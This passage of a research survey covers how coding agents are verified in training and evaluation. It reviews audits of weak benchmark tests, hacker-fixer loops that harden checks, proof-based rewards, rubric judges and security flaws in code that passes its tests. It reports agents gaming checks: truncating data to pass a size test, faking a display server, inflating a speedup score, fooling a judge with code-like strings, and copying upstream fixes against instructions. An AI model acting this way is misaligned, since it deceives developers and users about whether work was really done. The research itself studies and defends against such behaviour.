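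They define an oracle D as a partial function, which returns true or false for some sequences of inputs and observations and nothing for the rest. They also imagine a ground truth G that always gives the right answer. D is sound if everything it accepts is right (D(a) ⇒ G(a)) and complete if it accepts everything that is right (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). An unsound oracle produces false positives, and an incomplete one produces false negatives. In general, no oracle can be both sound and complete, and G is unknowable in all but the most trivial cases.

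Engineers have partial substitutes for a full oracle. A crash is wrong in almost any program. The previous version of a program can show how unchanged features should behave, and sometimes engineers know how two outputs must be related without knowing either output in advance. Barr and colleagues write that for everything else, the final source of information is a person who knows the informal expectations and norms. Their definition of an observation also includes execution time and power consumption, so a full oracle for a patch would have to include a limit on execution time.

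Many training tasks use success checks that developers wrote to test their own fixes. Those developers had little reason to test for mistakes that only someone else would make. *The Verification Horizon* also points out that the intent behind a pull request can depend on offline discussions, project conventions and maintainers' expectations, which the extracted instruction and tests may leave out.

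Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, an audit of coding benchmarks, describe the resulting gaps with three nested sets of behaviour:

B(T₀) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

Here B(T₀) is the behaviour that the tests assert, B(P) is what the task requires, explicitly or implicitly, and B(G) is everything the reference solution does, including incidental choices. A pass guarantees agreement only with B(T₀), the smallest set, so the agent can still get anything else in B(P) wrong.

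The boundary of B(P) is often unclear. One task in the audit requires a program to write its results to a file named in an option such as csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv. The reference solution also accepts file names that contain a colon. The task statement doesn't make this requirement clear, no test checks it, and many agents' patches don't support it. Yao and colleagues count this as a defect of the task, though a user whose file names contain colons might count it as a defect of the patches.

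### How often wrong code passes

Because the ground truth is missing, most auditors use the reference solution as a stand-in and look for a test that the reference passes and the agent's code fails.

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) added tests to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises that was then a standard benchmark. The average number of tests per exercise rose from about 10 to 764. Across 26 models, the largest drops in measured success rate ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model was allowed. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests scored higher than it on the expanded set.

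In one exercise, a function had to return the elements common to two lists, in sorted order. ChatGPT's code sorted them but then converted the result to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. The code still passed every original test because the inputs were small and the elements happened to come out sorted. Using [6, 8, 1] for both lists exposed the error.

Those models and exercises are now dated, but the problem persisted in tests from real software projects. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined patches from three agents that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. When they ran all of each project's tests instead of only the test files the benchmark uses, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the reference patch, and found that 29.6% behaved differently.

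A patch can differ from the reference and still be correct. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51, even with access to the issue, the reference and the tests, so the oracle problem affects auditors as well. If the sample is representative, about 11% of all passing patches were certainly wrong.

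One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Users reported that creating a point with evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even when the coordinates were real. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary numbers whenever evaluation was off. This removed the reported error and passed the tests, but it also let through imaginary coordinates, which the original code had correctly rejected. Half of the 22 wrong patches broke existing behaviour in a similar way, while six were incomplete repairs of the reported problem.

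Yao and colleagues studied newer agents and benchmarks, including three benchmarks designed specifically to avoid weak tests. For each passing run, one language model searched the task statement for requirements the code might violate and wrote tests for them. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a second model judged that it checked something the task required. Of 4,487 passing runs, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one of these tests. Counting those runs as failures would lower the agents' overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

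In one of those runs, a model had to make a compressed snapshot smaller than an earlier version. The official test compared only the two lengths. The model cut off the end of the compressed data and wrote in a code comment that this would "force it to be strictly smaller". The result was no longer valid compressed data.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tested how many tasks an agent could pass with a deliberately wrong patch. The agent, a language model, saw the issue, the key tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. Rajan ran each passing patch beside the reference to confirm that the two behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%) this way. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs.

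These figures replace earlier ones that other researchers still quote. Gupta and Joshi, for example, give 28.5% for SWE-bench Verified and at least 25% for R2E-Gym. Rajan later found that on three of the 14 SWE-bench tasks first counted as hackable, the patch assumed to be wrong was the correct repair. The current count for R2E-Gym is between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks, or 12.5% to 25%. Both samples are small, and the SWE-bench tasks come from only two projects.

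A difference from the reference may also be harmless here. If only differences on inputs described in the issue count, the rates fall to 8.2% for the weaker attacker and 21.8% for the stronger one.

Rajan also checked training data. The developers of SWE-smith, a set of coding tasks, trained an agent only on runs that passed the tests, and released those runs. Model reviewers judged 6.9% of the 873 patches that differed from the reference text to be wrong repairs. One of these checked for the exact path that the test used and skipped it. Another loaded 400 lexers (programs that split source code into tokens) instead of 589. The rate of wrong repairs was 5.4% in similar data from R2E-Gym.

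The audits count different things, which accounts for some of the spread in their results:

| Audit | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Passing patches on SWE-bench Verified that are certainly wrong (extrapolated) | about 11% |
| Yao and colleagues | Passing runs on five benchmarks that violate a requirement | 34.4% |
| Rajan | SWE-bench Verified tasks that accept a deviating patch from an attacker | 22.4% or 57.8% |
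| Rajan | Patches in SWE-smith's training data that are wrong repairs | 6.9% |
| Rajan | Passing patches by leading models on the DeepSWE benchmark that are wrong | 0.9% |

The last row conflicts with the TestJack audit, which rejected 43.5% of passing runs on DeepSWE, the 2026 benchmark. Rajan's review stages may explain the gap. Of 1,344 passing patches, 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two model reviewers agreed that 47 of these were wrong, but a stricter review confirmed only 12 and left 15 unsettled. The two audits may therefore have found similar rates of deviation but counted different deviations as errors. They also covered different models and runs, and Rajan describes 0.9% as a lower bound. Since no person checked the 12 confirmed errors or the rejected candidates, the true rate could be well above 1%, but there is little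 basis for choosing a single number.

### The reply that training must reach the gap

Defenders of programmatic checks can accept these audits and still argue that an omission matters only if an agent finds it during training. An attacker told to cheat and shown the reference patch will find holes that an ordinary agent never exploits. When Rajan withheld the patch from the stronger attacker, it succeeded on 32.0% of tasks instead of 57.8%. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, whether a model can learn to trigger a checker's error affects training more than how often the error occurs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with small models in which replacing leaky tests with stricter ones improved performance on held-out tasks by only 0.20 percentage points.

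This reply is a good reason not to treat an attack rate as a forecast. But the wrong repairs in SWE-smith's data came from agents attempting the tasks, not from an attacker. The repairs passed the tests, and the developers trained a model on them. The gaps an agent can find in the tests also change as agents improve, so a gap that was harmless in one round of training may cause harm in the next. With the same 49 tasks and the same prompt, the stronger attacker found passing but deviating patches for more than twice as many tasks as the weaker one.

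The reply also covers only damage, not missed improvement. In the example with ln f + ln q, an agent that stops at (8, 2) hasn't harmed the untested quality. Dividing the same effort as (5, 5) would be worth 3.22 instead of 2.77, but it would lower f, the only thing the reward measures.

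## Two proposed remedies: more complete checks and added judgement

Researchers have proposed two ways to cover what programmatic checks miss. The first is to make the checks more complete by adding tests, protections against cheating or formal specifications, so that a program still determines the reward. The second is to add judgement, usually from a language model that assesses what the tests don't cover. Some teams, including Qwen's, do both.

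### Generating the missing tests

A new test is a lasting fix because it runs on every later attempt and takes little compute. Writing thousands of extra tests by hand would be impractical, but language models can now do most of the writing.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) generated extra tests for SWE-bench. A model identified the file, then the function, then the lines where a new test belonged, and wrote the test. Like most audits, the system then compared agents' passing patches with the reference patch. When the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been too weak.

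One task was to make a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a plotting library, handle missing data. The original test used data with gaps in both x and y. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and from y separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed a generated one in which only x had a gap.

Yu and colleagues found such gaps in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 584 patches that had passed on those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. The true number of tasks with gaps is probably higher, because a gap was counted only if it had let some agent's wrong patch pass and a generated test happened to catch that patch. The model cost about $1.60 per task, and running the tests took 300 hours of machine time.

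They also found a fault that adding tests would not have fixed. The script that reads SWE-bench's test logs misread test names that spanned two lines, so the lists of required tests contained errors for 54.2% of the Verified tasks. Fixing the script exposed 79 more wrong patches that had counted as passes.

Another approach is to keep generating tests during training. *Code-A1* (2026) trains a test-writing model against a code-writing model. The test writer earns reward for valid tests and for tests that the code fails more often than earlier tests. It writes trivial tests if validity counts for too much, and risks writing incorrect ones if validity counts for too little.

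### Letting agents attack the check first

Agents can also pass by cheating. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without solving them. The models passed 323 of the tasks (16%) this way, even though they could not see the checks.

One task required a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents faked it in three ways. They installed empty packages with the right names, started a dummy process that looked like the display server, or replaced the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines. Blocking one of these leaves the other two, so Zhong and colleagues built a loop that repeats three steps:

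1. A "hacker" agent gets up to three attempts to pass the check without doing the task.
2. A "fixer" agent studies the successful attack and changes the check to block it.
3. A "solver" agent attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the system discards the change.

The hacker may read the check's source code, which an agent in training normally can't do. This lets a weak model find holes that only a stronger model would find without the source. KernelBench, for example, rewards agents for writing fast code for graphics chips, and its score is the reference program's running time divided by the agent's. A hacker that could read this formula slowed down the reference program and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. In 49 attempts without the source, no hacker found this exploit.

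Gemini 3 Flash ran the loop, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the repaired checks. Its attack success rate fell from 76% to 0% on KernelBench and from 39% to 17% on 77 terminal tasks. But on the terminal tasks, the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, debugging a logistic regression, the fixer added a test that compared gradients with a reference. The test blocked agents that faked convergence but also rejected honest solutions that added regularization, a standard technique that changes the objective.

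The KernelBench experiment shows how much the solver matters. To save money, the researchers used the fixed reference solution instead of a solver agent. The fixer blocked a standard function for submitting custom code, but the reference solution still passed because it never called that function. The final check rejected every honest solution that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had written. The researchers then showed the fixer these failures and had it relax the checks, which raised the pass rates for honest solutions to 98% and 92% without readmitting any attacks.

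Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, mostly removed this cost in October 2026. Their system first copies only the agent's expected output files into a separate sandbox and runs the check there, so the agent cannot tamper with the tests directly. Each repair must then pass a review of whether it changes the task, a replay of known honest solutions, and a fresh attempt by a solver. GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker model, repaired the checks for 102 terminal tasks. Claude Opus 5 then made three attempts of each kind per task:

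| Attempts by Claude Opus 5 that passed | Original check | Separate sandbox only | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with known exploits described | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the check's source code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The pass rate for honest work fell by about two percentage points. The test somewhat favoured this result because it used 102 tasks that Luna could solve and for which the researchers already had valid solutions to replay. The third row is more concerning. An agent in training rarely sees the source code, but it could learn some of what the code contains over thousands of rewarded attempts.

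Other gaps cannot be closed with this method. In one terminal task, the agent must destroy a file with several passes of the "shred" command. Shredding the file and deleting it normally leave the same observable state in the test environment, so no check of the final state can show which the agent did.

The loop also searches only for runs that pass without doing the task. Zeng and colleagues' system doesn't send legitimate completions to the fixer. A run that repairs the bug but leaves code nobody can maintain counts as legitimate, so the check doesn't change.

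### Proofs that cover every input

Tests check a program on a sample of its inputs, while a program verifier tries to prove that the program meets its specification for every allowed input. A specification is a formal statement of what the program must guarantee. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, "requires" clauses state what must be true of the inputs and "ensures" clauses state what must be true of the result. The verifier usually also needs hints, such as facts that stay true on every pass through a loop.

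*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses verifiers to compute a training reward. The agent gets partial credit for each proof obligation it meets, such as proving that an array index stays in bounds, and a large bonus for a complete proof. A pass-or-fail reward would give little signal because nearly all early attempts at a complete proof fail.

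An agent could still cheat by weakening the specification or by telling the verifier to assume the conclusion. An audit checks every submission for both, and its result outweighs the verifier's:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Complete proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
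| Proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or lower |

The share of held-out Dafny programs for which the agent wrote code and a complete proof rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a pass-or-fail reward and the same settings, the share reached 71.0%. This is some of the best evidence for the first camp, because a program supplied a detailed and well-guarded reward with no model judging the work.

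On a second set of tasks, taken from SWE-bench Verified, the share of complete proofs rose from 56.3% to 100%. But these proofs are about a separate Python model of the behaviour the repair requires, not the project's own code. When the agent also had to submit a patch for the real project, the share of patches that passed the project's withheld tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%.

A proof also covers only the properties in the specification. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, point out that every program satisfies the clause "ensures true", so a verifier will accept it for any code. Let P be the set of input-output pairs that a program can produce, and S the set that the specification allows. Verification establishes that

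P ⊆ S

It doesn't establish the reverse, S ⊆ P, so the specification may also allow results that nobody wants. For example, a method might be meant to return the largest number in a list of natural numbers, while its specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. A program that returned the sum of the list would also satisfy that specification.

Huang and colleagues train models to write tighter specifications for existing programs. They run the program on an input such as [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], record the correct answer, 5, and replace it with wrong ones, such as 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. A fourth case pairs an empty list with a wrong answer. Among specifications that the verifier accepts, the reward favours those that reject more of the wrong answers. The weak specification above, with empty lists also excluded, rejects only the 3 and scores 0.25. One that also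 requires the result to be an element of the list rejects the first three and scores 0.75.

This method measures a specification against the existing program, so it would treat a bug as correct behaviour. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't infer an intention that is absent from the code. Somebody must still supply that intention, and specifications for real software are long, with a median of 117 lines in the tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

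### When stricter tests reject good work

The main drawback of the first camp's approach is false negatives. OpenAI's 2026 review of the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter selected 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the 731 broken (27.4%). Experienced software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

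OpenAI describes four main problems. Some tests enforce implementation details that the instructions never mention, and so reject many working solutions. Some instructions omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer. Other instructions point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. Finally, some tests cover too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers marked this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark.

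The same benchmark is therefore too strict in some places and too lenient in others. According to OpenAI, it is too strict because developers wrote the tests to validate one particular change. Generated tests can also be too strict if they use the reference patch as ground truth, which is one reason Yu and colleagues needed people to review the discrepancies.

In training, an over-strict test rewards runs that happen to match the developer's choices and penalizes other correct runs. An agent can learn to guess those choices, but that is of little use to someone whose project has different ones.

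### Judging the task, and how the agent got its patch

The Qwen Team makes the fullest case for adding judgement. *The Verification Horizon* assesses a reward on three properties:

- **Scalability:** whether a team can produce the reward cheaply enough for training.
- **Faithfulness:** how much of what the user wants the reward reflects.
- **Robustness:** whether the reward stays accurate on varied and hostile inputs, and as the agent learns to exploit it.

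Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. Model judges are scalable and reflect what the user wants more faithfully, but an agent can exploit them as it gets stronger. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there aren't enough of them. The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as agents improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding the verification along with the agent.

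Judgement can be added before training, when tasks are chosen. The Qwen Team built an agent that explores a task's code and tests, then decides whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. On tasks labelled by people, the setup that best judged whether the tests match the instruction had an F1 score of 81.2 on that question and 90.8 on clarity. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. Mismatches are harder to spot because the agent has to work out from the code what the tests cover.

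Training on the tasks this judge approved gave better results on two of three SWE-bench variants and about the same on the third. Poor tasks were also much more common among those an earlier model had never solved, so some tasks that seemed hard were just badly specified. Like the reviewing agent for CodeMidas, this judge never supplies the reward.

Another use of judgement is to examine how the agent obtained its patch. An agent that copies the original developer's fix from the internet can submit exactly the right code, so no test of the code can reveal the copying. During training, the Qwen Team's monitor checks the commands an agent ran, the sites it visited and the files it opened or edited against a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original pull request. It penalizes runs that match. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of new runs and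 adds any recurring tricks to the list.

The Qwen Team compared an agent trained with the monitor and one trained without it on three SWE-bench variants. These are the averages:

| Share of runs | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests and matched a suspicious pattern | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests cleanly | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

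The last row is the sum of the first two. Anyone who looked only at the test results would have preferred the agent trained without the monitor, though more than 40% of its passes were suspect.

The same monitor supplied the penalties and the measurements, so a pass that used a trick missing from its list would count as clean. Some of the improvement could therefore come from agents switching to unlisted tricks. But the 20-point rise in clean passes is hard to explain that way alone, because those tricks would have had to work very often.

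For web pages, where appearance matters, the Qwen Team tried using scores from model judges as the reward. One judge scored the code and screenshots against a checklist. Agents trained with this kind of judge learned to write longer and longer code to raise their scores. A second judge scored the code together with recordings of a program clicking, scrolling and typing in the page. Agents trained with it produced better pages in tests, and their code stayed about the same length.

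The checklist judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual head-to-head comparisons. The agreement rate is more relevant to a reward because training depends on comparing individual attempts, so the rank correlations alone can make a judge look better than it is.

The Qwen Team regards users as the most faithful verifiers, and also trained on software engineers' reactions to a coding assistant. After the opening request, 76.6% of the engineers' messages were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Positive messages were rare because people tend to move on when something works. This feedback can cover anything the user cares about, but only if the user notices it.

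### Checklists written for each task

A checklist, or rubric, divides a judgement into small questions that a model can answer separately. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* by Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), an agent explores the project and writes a checklist for the task at hand. The items ask whether the patch changes no more than it needs to, meets the request, avoids cheating and should run properly. Each item i has a weight wᵢ from 1 to 3. A model judge reads the patch without running it and gives each item a mark sᵢ of 0 or 1. The score is

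S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Raghavendra and colleagues used this score to choose one of sixteen patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified. When the model Qwen3-Coder wrote the patches, the chosen patch passed the official tests 54.2% of the time. Choosing with agent-written tests gave 49.0%, choosing at random gave 39.6%, and a perfect choice would have given 65.6%. The checklists cost about half as much to write as the tests.

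The second camp's strongest evidence comes from patches that passed the tests but scored poorly on the checklist. In Matplotlib, another plotting library, saving certain figures caused a crash because one piece of code received no renderer (the component that draws the figure). An agent's patch returned a box of size zero whenever the renderer was missing. This stopped the crash and the tests passed, but the patch scored poorly on the checklist.

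For patches like this, 54% of the checklist's objections were useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case. The other 46% were not useful, for instance because the checklist required one particular solution. These figures come from GPT-5's classification of another model's objections on 100 tasks, so they depend on one model's judgement. If the proportion is roughly right, a reward based on every objection would often penalise good patches, as over-strict tests do.

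Raghavendra and colleagues only chose among finished patches and left training, which risks reward hacking, to future work. *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training agents, does use a checklist reward for software tasks. It puts 15% of the weight on the patch and 85% on how well the agent tested its own work, including whether a wrong patch would have failed those tests. The judge's scores rose during training, but the agent was being trained to raise them, so the rise is weak evidence that the work improved.

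### Paying for quality only after the tests pass

A cautious way to add judgement is to let it rank only the solutions that already pass. *Nanbeige 4.1-3B* (2026) describes a small model that first trained on the fraction of tests it passed, and then on a reward with a condition:

- If any test fails, R = R_format + R_correctness.
- If every test passes, R = R_format + R_correctness + R_time.

R_time is a bonus for efficient code. A judge model estimates how the program's running time grows with the size of its input, and compares this growth with that of the best known solution. Without the condition, a fast but wrong program could earn the bonus, and in a group of eight failures GRPO would favour the fastest one.

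The effect of the judge's bonus on training depends on how many runs pass. Suppose a pass is worth 1 and the judge adds 0.2 if the run is efficient. If three of eight runs pass and one of those is efficient, the efficient pass gets an advantage of +1.54, the other two passes get +1.15, and each failure gets −0.77, so the tests affect the result more than the judge does.

If all eight runs pass and three are efficient, the efficient ones get +1.29 and the other five get −0.77, the same as if three had passed and five had failed in ordinary pass-or-fail training. The size of the bonus makes no difference, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. On tasks that the agent always solves, the judge alone therefore determines the training signal, and it can penalize correct solutions as heavily as the tests would penalize wrong ones.

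During the second stage of Nanbeige's training, the time bonus rose substantially and correctness rose a little, so rewarding efficiency didn't visibly harm correctness. A similar bonus could reward readability or small patches. Giving the bonus only to solutions that pass the correctness check stops a bad judge from rewarding failures, but it doesn't stop the agent from fooling the judge about the quality being judged.

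### When an agent trains against the judge

In training experiments on *Gaia2*, a benchmark set in a simulated phone, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) found a drawback of adding judgement. The benchmark's check compares every action that changes something with a list of correct actions. It requires exact matches for details such as an email's identifier, and uses a model judge to decide whether free text means the same as the reference. In a test on 450 runs labelled by people, 99% of the runs that this combined check accepted were successes, compared with 53% of those that a model judge accepted on its own.

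The combined check was still weak on search tasks, where the only action to compare is the final message, so the result depends almost entirely on the judge. During training, agents learned to fill that message with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. One agent, asked which contact had the most calendar events, sent template code for counting events in place of the name. These strings caused the judge to accept wrong answers. Froger and colleagues then added a general check on the message's style, which stopped the exploit in later experiments.

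Two controlled studies, both on written answers rather than agents' actions, help explain when this happens. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to exploit the bias, and the judge's score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. Training with an unaltered judge raised a health benchmark score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The model exploited a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers.

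The bonus was large, so these experiments don't show how quickly an agent would find a subtler bias. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied judges with their natural faults. They trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge, and compared the judge's verdicts with those of three leading models. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of newly credited checklist items that all three leading models rejected.

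With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. A common mistake was to accept half of a two-part requirement as enough. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

Like a test suite, a checklist is a list of written conditions, so it can leave things out. Using a stronger judge did not fix this. Judges that used the checklist preferred the trained model's answers, while judges that saw no checklist preferred the answers from before training. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

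Researchers have started to adapt the first camp's methods to checklists. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a checklist before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some items at random during training, so that the list the agent trains against keeps changing.

### Where the camps disagree

The dispute is about which qualities can be written as rules, and whether a judge stays accurate while an agent trains against it.

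The first camp can easily write a rule when a program can check the condition by counting or comparing, such as counting payment requests or comparing a whole database with the expected one. It is much harder to write a rule that distinguishes fixing the root cause from hiding the symptom, as in the Matplotlib patch. A developer who knows the bug can write a test for that case, but the next patch may hide a different symptom.

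Some judgements can be turned into rules. In the Qwen Team's monitor, a reviewing agent finds a new trick, which is added to a list that applies to every later run. This works well for tricks that recur, but less well for qualities such as readability, which depend on the surrounding code.

A program can also check some of a judge's claims. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge programs from programming contests. When they rewarded it only for the right verdict, it almost stopped running the programs, because 85% of the programs in its training data were wrong and it could do well by guessing. They then gave most of the reward for producing an input that breaks the program. The share of wrong programs for which the judge found such an input rose from 40.6% to 62.7%, and its verdicts became more accurate.

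A judge like this can't reject a program with a persuasive argument alone, because it has to supply an input that breaks the program. It can still accept a faulty program, since failing to find a breaking input doesn't prove that none exists. The method also can't assess qualities such as readability, which don't depend on the program's input.

The evidence so far suggests that a judge is more likely to remain reliable during training if it is much stronger than the agent. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the strong judge had 120 billion parameters and the model it judged had 7 billion. A company training its most capable model has no stronger model to use as the judge. More complete checks are a partial answer to this problem, since Luna's repaired checks made cheating much harder for the stronger Opus 5, but the repairs protect only what the checks already measure.

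## Security flaws in code that passes its tests

Functional tests are a poor guide to security, because they run code on inputs that its developers expect, while an attacker looks for inputs that nobody listed. Suppose an agent has to write a function that lets users download reports from one folder, and it submits this:

```python
def download(name):
    return open("/srv/reports/" + name, "rb").read()
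```

Suppose an agent writes a function that takes a filename and returns the matching report. One test requests an existing report and checks its contents. Another requests a missing report and checks for an error. The function passes both tests. But if a user requests "../../etc/passwd", the function returns the server's list of user accounts, because each ".." moves up one folder and the path leads out of the reports folder. An outcome reward based on these tests gives this function a 1, the same as a version that first checks whether the path stays inside the folder.

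Code that returns files from a folder by name must never return a file from outside that folder, whatever name it is given. Tests of the feature usually don't try names designed to make it do so.

A test that checks only the output may miss a security flaw even when the input is hostile. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes two programs that receive a malicious file path. Both return nothing and exit normally, but one rejects the path, while the other tries to open the file and happens to fail. The difference is visible only in a trace of the execution.

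### Scoring function and security together

*BaxBench* (2025) was an early benchmark to test the same program for both correctness and security. In its 392 tasks, which covered 28 scenarios in each of 14 programming frameworks, 11 models wrote the server side of web applications. The benchmark then ran attacks on the finished applications. According to Kadam, the attacks succeeded on around half of each model's correct programs. Models have improved since then. In Kadam's October 2026 re-evaluation, the leading closed models wrote correct and secure applications on 56% to 59% of the tasks in a single attempt.

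*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on a harder task, adding a feature to a large existing project. Its benchmark, SusVibes, is built from 186 vulnerabilities that developers had introduced into open-source Python projects and later repaired. For each vulnerability, the researchers take the version of the project from before the repair, delete the vulnerable feature and ask an agent to write it again. The request describes what the feature should do but doesn't mention the security risk. The project's older tests check whether the feature works, and the tests added with the repair check whether it is secure.

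The builders accept a task only if the original vulnerable code passes the functional tests and fails the security tests. Every task therefore has a known example of unsafe, human-written code that passes its functional tests. The average task has 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests.

The agent that most often produced working code, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, passed the functional tests on 57.0% of tasks but passed both the functional and security tests on only 11.8%. About four in five of its working solutions were therefore insecure. One task was to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a web framework. If an account has no usable password, secure code runs a dummy check so that the reply takes about the usual time. The agent's version replied immediately, so an attacker could time the replies to find out which usernames exist. A test that checks only whether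 the function accepts the password cannot detect this flaw.

Those models are now old, but the gap remains. In Kadam's re-evaluation, every leading model, closed or open, wrote code that passed the functional tests but failed the security tests on 38% to 44% of SusVibes tasks. Some other 2026 results are worse. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *AuraForge*, a system for building security training tasks, that GPT 5.6 Sol wrote working code on 84.4% of SusVibes tasks and secure working code on 21.5%, a gap of 63 points.

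Some SusVibes scores may also reflect copying. Wang and colleagues examined 5,174 runs in which agents could access the internet and the project's history, although the instructions told them not to look up the original implementation. Agents found and used that implementation in 16% of the runs, and one model did so in up to 40% of its runs.

*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent the same job a developer was doing when they first introduced a vulnerability. The benchmark has 105 tasks from 41 projects in C and C++, languages in which memory errors are a common source of vulnerabilities. The agent's code has to behave like the developer's on the project's tests and resist an attack that worked against the developer's code. A static analyser, which searches source code for risky patterns without running it, also checks for new flaws.

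The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote correct code on 46.7% of tasks and correct, secure code on 23.8%. The second figure may be slightly too low because it excludes any code that triggered an analyser warning. When the researchers inspected 120 flagged programs, they judged about half harmless, 39% risky under some conditions and 11% definitely vulnerable. But only 4.9% of all solutions failed because of these warnings alone, so counting the harmless ones as secure would barely change the overall results.

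In DualGauge, Patir and colleagues give models tasks with no surrounding project. Each of the 307 tasks is a plain-language description, with functional and security tests written from that description. None of ten models passed both sets of tests on as many as 15% of tasks in Python, C++ or JavaScript, although the strongest had a functional pass rate of nearly 39% in Python. Across 42 model configurations compared in Python, larger size, longer reasoning and specialization in code did not reliably increase the share of tasks on which both sets of tests passed.

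This seems to conflict with Kadam's finding that stronger models write safer code. Across thirteen current models, scores for code that is both correct and secure correlated strongly with scores on programming contests (0.95 and 0.97 on two benchmarks). Part of this correlation arises because a model can't score well on the joint measure if its code doesn't work. But the stronger models' code also triggered fewer security warnings per line, so they do seem to write safer code.

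Models can improve more at writing working code than at writing secure code. With the SWE-agent framework, Gemini 3 Pro wrote working code on twice as many SusVibes tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro. On tasks that all the compared models had solved, its code was secure only about 1.3 times as often as the older model's, and with the other two agent frameworks the older model's code was secure more often.

### What agents' own testing corrects

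The agents in these benchmarks can run their code, read the errors and try again, for up to 200 steps in SusVibes. This lets them fix mistakes that cause a visible failure, such as a crash or a wrong answer. The flaw in the download function above causes no visible failure unless the agent thinks to try an attack.

In DualGauge, two of three coding agents (Codex, OpenHands and Claude Code) did no better than a comparable model that answered directly. DualGauge's tasks put agents at a disadvantage because they provide no existing project or tests to work with. But agents in SusVibes and SecureVibeBench had whole projects available, and much of the working code they wrote was still insecure.

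*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,030 runs by seven agent frameworks on security-related coding tasks. In 170 of them (16.5%), the code passed the available functional checks but a manual review confirmed a vulnerability. The agent had left out a necessary protection in 48.2% of these cases, introduced a new flaw in 30.6%, and added too weak a protection in 21.2%. Having a second agent review the code doesn't necessarily prevent such flaws.

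One agent had to repair a program that inserted users' text into a system command, which lets an attacker add commands of their own. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but kept the unsafe call. The tests used only harmless text, so the patch passed.

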